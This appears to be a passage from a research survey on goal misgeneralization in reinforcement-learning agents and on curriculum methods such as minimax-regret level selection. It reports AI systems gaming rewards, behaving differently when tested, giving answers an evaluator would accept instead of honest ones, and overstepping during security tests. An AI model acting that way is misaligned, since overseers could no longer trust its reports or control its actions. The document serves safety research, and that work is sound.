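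In POET, a walker learned to stand upright only after a detour through a level with stumps. A single run can't show whether that result was likely, but forking the run many times from a point before the detour could. If nearly every fork produced an upright walker by some route, then the result was likely and only the detour through the stumps was an accident, whereas if only a few did, the result itself was an accident.

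Forks would also provide the missing measurement of how much warning observers get. Hughes and colleagues note that an observer could estimate expected error by averaging over identical copies of a system. Researchers could show people, or a forecasting model, the record up to the fork, ask them to predict each later stage, and score the predictions against what happens in all the copies. The scores would show how error varies with lead time in a real system, replacing invented formulas like 1 − t/T.

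The main obstacle to forking a run is saving its state. With a self-contained simulator, this only takes enough disk space. Sheth and colleagues warn that intermediate feedback from the environment and a system's internal states are difficult to recreate. If an agent has been sending emails or browsing live websites, part of the state is in the outside world, where nobody can restore it. Sheth and colleagues also argue that cascading effects make it hard to trace an outcome to a cause by changing the starting conditions. This is a fair objection to comparing two runs, but a weaker one to comparing a hundred forks, because the experimenter can then measure how often an outcome occurs without tracing every step that led to it.

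### Ninety anecdotes

Surprises in digital evolution are common enough that researchers swap stories about them. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked the field's mailing lists for such stories, received 90 submissions, and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. In some, evolution scored well on a badly chosen fitness function, the score that decides who reproduces, without doing what the experimenter intended. In others, it exploited bugs that nobody knew about, found better solutions than the experimenter thought possible, or arrived at something that already existed in nature. In one story, digital organisms behaved differently when they were being tested.

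The collection is good evidence that competent people get surprising results in many kinds of system, but it cannot be used to estimate how often. Researchers sent in the stories they remembered, the editors picked the best, and nobody counted the runs that went as expected. Lehman and colleagues also acknowledge that surprise is subjective, and they ask readers to allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an event was easy to foresee. To measure a rate, experimenters would have to write down their predictions before each run and report every run.

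The stories also don't fit neatly with the contrast that Sheth and colleagues draw between open-ended systems and those with a fixed reward. The badly chosen fitness functions were fixed objectives, and their results still surprised the people who wrote them. A fixed reward lets people predict that the score will go up, but that isn't enough to predict what the agent will do to raise it. And when evolution in a computer finds a solution that nature had already found, the result may surprise the experimenter, but it is evidence that evolution is repeatable.

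### Regular trends and single results

Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended search may have higher-level regularities that people could predict and exploit, even where the details are chaotic. The replays give this some support, since Lenski's twelve populations gained fitness along similar paths and the runs in Cosmos changed at similar rates. Something similar may well be true of trained agents. A developer could then forecast the average score after another month of training without knowing which skills will produce it.

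That would be useful for planning and for noticing when a run departs from its trend, but less useful when the danger lies in one particular skill. A forecast of average fitness across Lenski's flasks would have been quite accurate without indicating that any of the bacteria would evolve the ability to use citrate. The frozen samples held some evidence of this, since the odds of evolving the ability had risen by generation 20,000, more than 11,000 generations before it appeared. But the researchers ran the replays that revealed the change only afterwards, when they knew which ability to look for.

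## Mistaken goals learned in procedurally generated worlds

Training can leave an agent with a goal that nobody predicted. Such a goal may be hard to notice because the agent can behave well until its surroundings change. The clearest experiments on this use video games with procedurally generated levels, which a program lays out at random.

### What counts as a mistaken goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations in agents trained by reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. By their definition, an agent trained on a reward R misgeneralizes its goal when it earns little of R in an environment unlike those it trained in because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward R′.

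In goal misgeneralization, an agent trained with a correct reward keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained to fetch a coin in a platform game might still clear every pit but run past the coin, and so score badly. This differs from two other failures. If new scenery makes the agent fall into pits, it has lost its competence. If its designers accidentally rewarded it for running right, it scores well even when it runs past the coin, because the reward itself is wrong. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization could be more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

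To make "appearing to optimize" precise, they adapt a test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. The test compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what happened in one attempt. On the first, the system is an agent that pursues some reward function R. On the second, it is a device that follows some rule d for turning observations into actions, whether or not the rule serves any purpose. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is:

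- Agent: p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions
- Device: p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules

Here η is the prior plausibility of each reward function or rule. A common choice for p(τ | R) makes a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with the reward it earns under R. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average, meaning that the agent fails at the intended task but some goal explains its behaviour better than an unoptimized policy does.

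Langosco and colleagues tried the test in a small grid where every open square was a possible goal. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, the same as to one that always found the goal. A policy that had memorized a single route and moved randomly elsewhere got 0.07. These were clear-cut cases, and the grid was small enough to list every goal. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for their games the researchers watched the agents and proposed a goal that fit their behavior.

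They also name two conditions that must hold before the failure can arise:

1. The training environments are diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions, and any change makes it incompetent.
2. Some proxy goal goes along with the intended goal in training but comes apart from it later.

Neither condition guarantees the failure, since an agent could still learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn the proxy when the proxy is easier to learn, for instance because it depends on simpler features or yields reward more often.

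### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

The four main experiments adapt games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games built for studying generalization. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the levels competently but usually ran past the coin. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin still had some influence.

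The agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the end wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent continued through it in all 114 attempts in which it reached the wall.

The learning algorithm has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic had also failed to learn that the coin was the goal. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it. The two parts had learned different proxies for the goal, so a developer who inspected the critic would have wrongly predicted what the agent would do.

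In the first maze experiment, a mouse had to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. In the second, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and in the test the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the line blocked the way). This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and nothing in its training indicated that they did.

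The last game rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display. The proxy, collecting keys, was a means to the intended goal, and the agent kept pursuing it after extra keys had stopped being useful.

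The gem result turned out to be more complicated than a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that shrinking the images shown to the agent had made lines vanish about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference, simplified the mazes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line and others the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seed.

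This is probably because computers store yellow as a mixture of red and green. An agent that had learned to find its target through the green channel could see a green line, while one that used the red channel could not. Nothing in the task favoured either channel. Among another 512 agents, also identical except for the seed, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line but was still fully competent. If one agent in 512 behaves like this, a developer who trained nine would have less than a 2% chance of seeing it.

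### Variety in the right feature

All these agents trained on a great variety of levels. According to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), each of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking networks trained on 100,000 generated mazes. The walls changed from maze to maze, so the mouse learned to find its way through any maze. But when the cheese is always in the corner, no number of mazes can teach the mouse that its goal is the cheese rather than the corner.

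When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably, and more randomization helped further. In the maze, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right and gradually enlarged that region, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The results probably differ because a randomly placed coin often makes running to the end a failure, whereas heading for the top right remains a good first move if the cheese is always somewhere near there.

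Open-ended training can make goal misgeneralization more or less likely. Its growing supply of varied tasks is an excellent way to produce robust skills, which are the first condition for misgeneralization. The second condition is a proxy that matches the intended goal throughout training. Whether such a proxy exists depends on which features the task generator varies, and this can hardly be inferred from the number of levels. XLand does well because it varies the goals themselves, so an agent that always went to purple spheres would soon fail. But a generator varies only the features its designers thought to vary, and a proxy can depend on anything they left fixed.

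As in the maze with red doors, training scores cannot reveal the mistake, and some rules for selecting levels could even keep the agent from unlearning it. If CoinRun had POET's filter against levels that are too hard, an agent that ran past coins would score zero on many levels with a moved coin, and the filter might remove the levels that would have corrected the mistake. A rule that favors high-regret levels should have the opposite effect, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that it helps in simple grid worlds.

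The order of the tasks may matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in generated mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then retrained copies of them on a second object. They then had 108 agents choose between pairs of objects in 276 test environments. After the second stage, the agents were still drawn to features of the first target, even when those features had no part in the second goal. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger and they learned to value the new feature much less. Swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

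Brown and Young also found that shape usually counted for more than colour, the reverse of what the gem experiment suggested, so a bias measured in one set-up is a poor guide to biases in another. The persistence of biases is more worrying for open-ended training, which puts agents through long sequences of tasks. The corrective levels in CoinRun were part of the training mix, and they might work less well if they were introduced only after the agent had learned to run right. However, Brown and Young's agents went through only two stages, and a simple model could predict much of their behaviour from their training history.

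### A broader definition and a continual learner

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the failure for any learning system, not just those that use reinforcement learning. Under their definition, the system's behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal, even though it still has the capabilities the intended goal requires. An agent that ran right because it could not jump high enough to reach the coin might count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' test, but not under this definition. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also requires robust capability, to distinguish a failure to pursue the right goal from a lack of skill.

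One of Shah and colleagues' five examples comes from a three-dimensional world in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, another player always knew the order, and the agent learned to follow it. Training never varied that player's reliability. When the researchers substituted a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected penalties.

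In another example, an agent needed shields to survive monsters during short training episodes. It kept collecting shields in longer episodes, where apples would have earned it more reward. The language model Gopher was given a few worked arithmetic examples that required questions to obtain missing values. It then generated redundant questions when no values were missing.

An open-ended system never stops learning, so it can correct a mistaken goal when a new task exposes it. But it does so only after acting on the goal, and some actions leave it nothing to learn from. Shah and colleagues tested a similar case with an agent that learned continually in a world of trees. The agent learned to chop trees as fast as it could and drove them extinct, although chopping sustainably would have earned more reward. The trees eventually came back and the agent recovered. In *More examples of goal misgeneralization*,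 a post about the paper, the team points out that the loss would have been permanent in a slightly different world.

The same post describes how much work the examples took. In the monster game, the agent at first ran away instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. They also tried to show that a language model trained to summarize news would invent facts when it summarized essays, but its behaviour was merely odd and did not look like competent pursuit of a goal. Only two of the five examples appeared without deliberate effort to produce them, the sphere-following agent and InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave advice on robbing a grocery store. The experiments therefore show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they give little evidence of how often it does.

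InstructGPT may not be a clear case of learning a mistaken goal. OpenAI had told the people who rated the model's answers to prioritize helpfulness over harmlessness, so the advice might have earned a high rating, in which case the problem would be the reward. Settling this would require knowing how the raters would have scored a polite refusal.

### Language-model agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the 2022 coin experiment. The obvious test for today's agents would be to train a language model in thousands of generated environments that all share one feature, then vary that feature. Nobody seems to have published such a test yet, but several results come close.

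In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent on 500 factual questions, which call for web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for running code. In one version, every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that looked like the label of a web index. The researchers then added the tag to school mathematics problems from another dataset. The agent searched the web on 40.1% of these problems with the tag and on 0.9% without it.

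The agent did not develop a comparable habit of running code when the mathematics problems in training carried tags that looked like computer code. Yang and colleagues link this to competence, because the agent became much better at the factual questions during training but hardly improved at mathematics. That fits Langosco and colleagues' first condition, but competence alone was not enough. When factual questions carried the code-like tags instead, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. The model's existing association between web indexes and searching apparently made the shortcut much easier to learn.

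This does not meet Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. Accuracy on the tagged school problems was 83.0%, against 84.4% without the tag, so the agent was still earning most of its reward. It had learned a mistaken rule for choosing a tool, but there is no evidence that it had acquired a goal of searching. The training set was also fixed. The result matters mainly because an ordinary check of final answers would hardly have revealed the habit.

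*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, put language models in four games with built-in loopholes. IBM Research explains in *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* that in one game, models met harmful and harmless requests written in different styles and came to rely on the style rather than any safety principle. This resembles the yellow line example. The other games, such as one that let a model alter its own score, are closer to examples of badly written rewards.

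Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives evidence from a commercial training run. During training in February, the model Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic traced this to other training environments whose prompts did include a reviewer, and went back three days to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared. This is the closest parallel to the moved coin in CoinRun for a system trained across many environments. But Anthropic found the habit alongside signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task, so the two problems are hard to separate.

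Anthropic later flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. CoinRun with the coin always on the right has none of these problems. Each level works and the reward is correct, so reviewers who inspected environments one at a time could well pass all of them.

Some odd behaviour in language-model agents has other causes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight model a grid to cross that contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This resembles the behaviour of the keys-and-chests agent, but the researchers had only prompted the model, not trained it on these grids. Misaligned acts also do not always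 come from mistaken goals. When Claude models broke into real systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning but no goals beyond the assigned task.

### Whether the agent really has a goal

Saying that an agent learned a mistaken goal may only redescribe what it did. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measuring goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, and cannot be an objective measure of the system itself. A mouse that walks to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and one can refine such descriptions endlessly. The CoinRun agent has the same problem, since "move right" and "go to the wall" described its behavior equally well at first.

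But those two descriptions made different predictions, and the permeable wall showed which was right. A description that merely restated the agent's behavior could not have made a wrong prediction. The agent-and-device test can also reject the goal-based description, as it did for the policy with a memorized route. Brown and Young provide the strongest evidence of this kind. For each agent, they gave each of 24 objects a single score, fitted the scores to some of the agent's choices, and used them to predict the rest. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Training had not required such consistency, and an agent without stable preferences would not show it.

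Examining a system's internals is less helpful for identifying its goal than one might hope. Arghal and colleagues could decode a rough map of the grid and some planned moves from their model's internal activity, but these do not show what goal the model has. In CoinRun, the internal evidence from the actor conflicted with that from the critic.

For safety purposes, a goal can simply be a compact prediction of what an agent will do, and Langosco and colleagues need nothing stronger. The objection still has some force, because a prediction can hold in every test so far and fail in the next one. For example, "it goes for yellow things" accurately described the gem-seeking agent, but the description failed when Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested similar agents with a green line.

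## Choosing training tasks so that mistaken goals are corrected

An agent can appear to pursue the intended goal in every test until someone tries a level that reveals a different one. If a task generator found that level during training, the agent would lose reward there and could still learn the intended goal. This is the strongest argument that open-ended training can make agents safer, because a generator that adapts to the agent, unlike a fixed one, can search for levels that expose its mistakes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, develops this argument with two theorems and experiments.

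### Levels that separate two goals

Suppose the designers want a mouse to reach the cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. A level separates the two goals by an amount C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns over C less than the best possible true return. If every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, the level does not separate them. This happens when the cheese is in the top left corner, because the shortest route to the cheese is also the shortest route to the corner.

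The definition is one-sided because training discourages the proxy only where pursuing it can reduce true reward. Moving the cheese does not always correct the mistaken goal. If walls completely enclose the cheese, no policy can reach it, so the mouse learns nothing from failing.

The share of levels that separate the mistaken goal from the intended one is α in training and β in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1. Whether the mistaken goal survives training then depends on what the training process optimizes.

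Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for *maximum expected value*, the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels. The alternative is *minimax expected regret*. An agent's regret on a level is the gap between the return the best possible policy would get there and the return the agent gets. For each policy, one finds the mix of levels on which its average regret is highest, then picks the policy for which this worst figure is lowest. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept any policy within a tolerance ε of it. Write V(π, Λ) for the average true return of policy π on a mix of levels Λ, and G(π, Λ) for its average regret. The two criteria are:

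- Maximum expected value: V(π, Λ_train) ≥ max V(π′, Λ_train) − ε, with the maximum over all policies π′.
- Minimax expected regret: max G(π, Λ) ≤ min max G(π′, Λ) + ε, with each maximum over all mixes Λ and the minimum over all policies π′.

They prove one theorem about each criterion:

- If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, some policy meets the expected-value criterion in training, yet is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there.
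- Every policy that meets the minimax-regret criterion comes within ε of the best true return in deployment, for any mix of levels from the space that the generator can search.

The result on expected value shows only that a bad policy can pass, not how often training would produce one. The proof for minimax regret assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so a single policy could in principle be optimal on every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the one in deployment. If the generator finds only a mix whose regret is within δ of the worst, this bound rises to ε + δ.

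Suppose a corner-seeking mouse scores 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on separating ones, while a cheese-seeking mouse scores 1 on both. Suppose also that separating levels make up 1% of training and 90% of deployment.

| Policy | Average return in training | Average return in deployment | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

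With a tolerance of 0.02, the corner-seeking mouse passes the expected-value criterion because it is only 0.01 below the best average. It fails the minimax-regret criterion because its regret is 1 on separating levels. A generator that selects high-regret levels can present only these levels until the mouse changes its behaviour.

Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret would not work, because a maze with unreachable cheese gives the lowest return of all. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner mazes, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the stored training levels for most training mixes, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Choosing by high regret avoids unsolvable mazes because even the best possible policy scores zero in them, so their regret is zero.

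### Approximating the generator

No practical method can search every mix of levels, so researchers use approximations, known as unsupervised environment design. *PACE* (2026) describes PAIRED, the earliest of these methods based on regret. PAIRED trains a second agent alongside the first and rewards a level generator for levels where the second does well and the first does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead used two methods that work from a stored collection of levels.

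Prioritized level replay alternates between two kinds of step. In one, it draws new random levels and runs the agent on them without training to estimate the agent's regret. In the other, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. It stores the levels with the highest estimated regret, so the agent can train repeatedly on a rare level where it fails, but only after that level has been drawn at random.

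ACCEL adds a step that makes small random changes to the stored levels and estimates the agent's regret on the results. In the main experiments, it could add or remove walls or move the mouse's starting point, but not the cheese. It could therefore make more variants of a rare separating level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

Both methods need a figure for regret. The realistic estimate subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it has ever obtained there. For comparison, the researchers also computed the exact best possible return with a route-finding algorithm, which is feasible only because the mazes are small and simple.

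### Results in three grid worlds

The experiments use simplified versions of the mazes and the keys-and-chests game from the earlier work on goal misgeneralization, all on 13-by-13 grids. In one maze world, the cheese is usually in the corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the keys-and-chests game, ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, while separating levels have ten keys and three chests, so an agent that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of separating levels in the underlying training mix from one in 100,000 to one in ten, included 0 and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on separating levels.

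Agents trained on random levels misgeneralized unless enough of those levels required different behavior for the proxy goal than for the intended one. These separating levels had to make up about 10% of training in the corner and keys worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. The agents that misgeneralized still did well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy competently on separating levels, so incompetence does not explain their low scores there.

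The regret-based methods usually still worked at lower shares. In the corner world, all of them worked at 1%, and some worked below that. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The main methods failed when the share was zero, because they had no separating levels to amplify. A variant of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere, or switch the numbers of keys and chests, succeeded even at zero.

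Longer training on random levels was a poor substitute for choosing levels by regret. In the dish world, it gradually corrected the mistake when 0.1% of levels were separating, as we would expect if more training shrinks the tolerance ε. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps on random levels achieved less than 200 million steps with most regret-based methods. The regret-based runs took about twice as long per step, but this is small compared with the 7.5-fold difference in the number of steps.

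In the dish world, the thresholds also depended on the set-up. The researchers gave the mouse six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to make the proxy easier to learn. With a single copy of each, even random levels gave fairly good results at small shares. The 1% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many corrective tasks another system would need. In the corner world, the researchers also found that individual agents could still miss cheese in particular places despite doing well elsewhere.

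The worst result came from ACCEL with estimated regret in the keys world, where it did worse than training on random levels. Separating levels there have few chests, so the agent seldom gets a high return by luck. Because its best past return stays low, the estimate misses much of the regret. ACCEL then multiplies the wrong levels, which makes training worse.

### Missing the levels that matter

The failure in the keys world points to a general weakness in estimating regret from an agent's best past return. If a mouse has never reached the cheese in a particular maze, its best past return there is zero, so its estimated regret is also zero, although its true regret is 1. This kind of estimate can reveal a mistake only if the agent sometimes does the right thing by accident, which happens less often the more consistently it pursues the wrong goal.

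Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, had already found problems with the standard estimates of regret in a robot-navigation simulator. They collected 2,500 levels, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. An estimate based on the best past return was slightly correlated with the success rate, and did not pick out the levels that the robot solved only some of the time. As a result, much of the training took place on levels the robot had already mastered. Regret itself worked well in settings simple enough for it to be computed.

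Their remedy is to choose levels by *learnability*, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and choosing levels this way beat the regret-based methods in four test domains. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score. Its drawback for correcting goals is that a mouse that always ignores the cheese has p = 0 on separating levels, so those levels score zero, the same as unsolvable mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that researchers have not studied how the method affects goal misgeneralization.

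A newer estimate of regret might do better. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) used mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the agent must first fetch a key. Few randomly generated mazes have this feature. Prioritized level replay did extremely badly with either of the two standard estimates, and selection by learnability also did poorly. The new score compares the agent's actual return with the highest return its own value estimates predicted along the way. A large drop suggests that the agent could have done better. Using this score improved every method tested.

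In principle, the score is well suited to exposing mistaken goals. If a mouse has learned to expect reward in the corner, its value estimate will rise as it approaches the corner and fall when no reward comes. But value estimates can also be too high in unsolvable mazes, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. That rule would also discard the separating levels on which the mouse has never reached the cheese. An independent check that a level can be solved, such as a route-finder or a second agent with a different training history, would avoid this problem.

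Scale is another obstacle. When Mead and colleagues enlarged the training mazes from 13 by 13 to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, methods that rely on random levels performed much worse than a trained generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it. Training with the generator took about four times as long. These experiments tested whether agents could solve mazes, not whether they had learned mistaken goals, but a method that rarely finds mazes needing a key could easily miss rare separating levels too.

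### Wrong rewards and missing levels

Even a perfect measure of regret can mislead training if the reward is wrong. The theorem on minimax regret assumes a reliable reward for the true goal on separating levels, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in exactly such corner cases. A regret-based generator could then make matters worse. Suppose that in one maze in 100,000 a bug rewards the mouse for reaching the dish instead of the cheese. Training on random levels would hardly be affected. But a mouse that goes for the cheese in that maze has high regret under the faulty reward, so the generator will keep presenting the maze until the mouse goes for the dish. If nothing distinguishes the faulty mazes from the others, the mouse may learn to go for the dish in the others too.

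*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a related result for agents trained to answer questions. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent will give the answers the evaluator would accept instead of honest ones. Finding more cases that are hard for the evaluator would not help, because each would teach the agent the same pattern.

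This matters more now that language models write training environments. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one language model both designs environments and learns to act in them. As designer, it writes a complete program for each environment, including the reward, along with a hint. The designer's reward is how much the hint raises the agent's score, which serves as an estimate of regret. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat the best method using fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight benchmarks.

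A hint could expose a mistaken goal that doesn't show in the agent's record. If the mouse goes to the cheese only when given a hint about where it is, the gap between its scores with and without the hint shows that the maze was solvable and that the mouse had been going elsewhere. However, both scores come from reward code that the model wrote. Liu and colleagues discard programs that do not run and include measures against reward hacking, but a program can run without errors and still reward something its designers did not want. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, reasoning and tool use, so the gains are evidence that the agent is more capable but little evidence about its goals.

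The guarantee is also limited to levels the generator can produce. If the generator can never move the cheese out of the corner, the corner-seeking mouse has zero regret on every level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes the general point that if two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, a method that does not favour one capable agent over another may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. SPADE's designer can in principle write any environment that a computer can run, which removes many fixed limits, but a level on which the two goals call for different behaviour helps only if the designer writes it.

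Low regret also does not guarantee safety. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that results stated relative to the best possible performance cannot distinguish beneficial outcomes from harmful ones. If the reward only counts cheese, a mouse that stands still and a mouse that wrecks the maze both score zero. A tolerance of 0.02 also allows an agent to fail completely in one attempt out of fifty. Marklund and colleagues propose comparing an agent's performance with what would have happened had nobody deployed it, and counting anything below that baseline as harm. The harm is more catastrophic the further performance falls towards the value of a world whose condition is unrelated to human preferences.

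### When training stalls on hopeless levels

The proof for minimax regret relied on the agent seeing the whole level. When the agent sees only part of it, the generator can choose unhelpful levels even if it estimates regret perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) calls this problem *regret stagnation*. In its example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent but have the goal in different arms. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for choosing the wrong arm. It can only guess, which gives an average of 0, so its regret stays at 1 however long it trains. The generator can also produce ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9 for success and 0 for failure. Regret in these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so a generator that maximizes regret presents only T-mazes, and the agent never practices on the ordinary mazes,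 where it could learn.

The same problem could leave a mistaken goal uncorrected. Suppose a level space contains both the T-mazes and cheese mazes that give a reward of at most 0.9. A mouse that guesses evenly in the T-mazes and always heads for the corner in the others has a worst-case regret of 1, the lowest any policy can achieve. It therefore meets the minimax criterion without learning to seek cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by raising the permitted shortfall from ε to ε + g, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest regret achievable on the deployment levels. If the mouse is deployed only in cheese mazes that it can see in full, g is 1, which makes the guarantee useless.

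The remedy from Beukman and colleagues first trains the agent on the levels with the highest regret. It then preserves the agent's behavior in the situations that arise there, sets those levels aside, and repeats the process on the rest. They tested it in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct, where the answer was sometimes visible and the stakes were ten times higher when it was hidden. Prioritized level replay trained its agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and that agent did badly even when it could see the right lever. The agent trained with the new method always chose correctly when the answer was visible and guessed just as well as the other agent when it was hidden. But the method requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels, and this is difficult to work out beyond small simulators.

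Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no agent could remove, and they say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that crude estimates of regret concentrate training less on levels where the regret cannot be removed. Correcting mistaken goals requires better estimates above all, but these could make stagnation more common unless the selection rule also changes.

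### Competence without the right goal

Researchers developed regret-based environment design mainly to make agents learn faster and cope with unfamiliar levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that it could make matters worse if it does this without correcting the agent's goal. A generator that cannot move the cheese can still make the mazes harder by rearranging the walls, and so train a mouse to reach the corner of almost any maze.

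Abdel Sadek and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about more capable systems, because these should also be better at finding the levels on which an agent goes wrong. This is plausible where the reward is sound and someone else can check it. It is less reassuring when the same model writes and solves the tasks, as in SPADE, because a misunderstanding of what people want could affect both the tasks and the solutions.

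Timing may also matter, because early goals persisted for a long time in the agents that Brown and Young retrained. In the grid worlds, high-regret levels were selected from the start of training, so the results do not show how well this selection would correct a goal that an agent had already learned.

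## AI-generating algorithms and their particular risks

In the systems described so far, people mostly chose the agent's network, its learning rule and the space of possible levels, and left only the choice of levels to the algorithm. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed leaving nearly all of these choices to an algorithm. An AI-generating algorithm would start from something simple and learn how to produce general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. Clune argued that this might be the fastest route to general AI, and that it was more dangerous than the usual one.

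### The three pillars

The first pillar is the network's architecture, the way its parts connect. A search tries many architectures and keeps those that learn well, so no researcher has to design one. By 2019, such searches had produced the best results on ImageNet.

The second pillar is the learning rule. One family of methods keeps a standard rule but searches for starting weights from which a network learns quickly. The best-known of these methods, MAML, looks for the weights θ that minimize Σ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)), where Lᵢ(θ) is the error on task i and α sets the size of a training step. The expression in the outer brackets gives the weights after one small step on task i, so the sum is the total error after one step on each task. The other family trains a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, until it can learn through its own activity. Such an agent can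 pick up a new skill while its weights stay the same, so a developer who compared saved weights would see no change.

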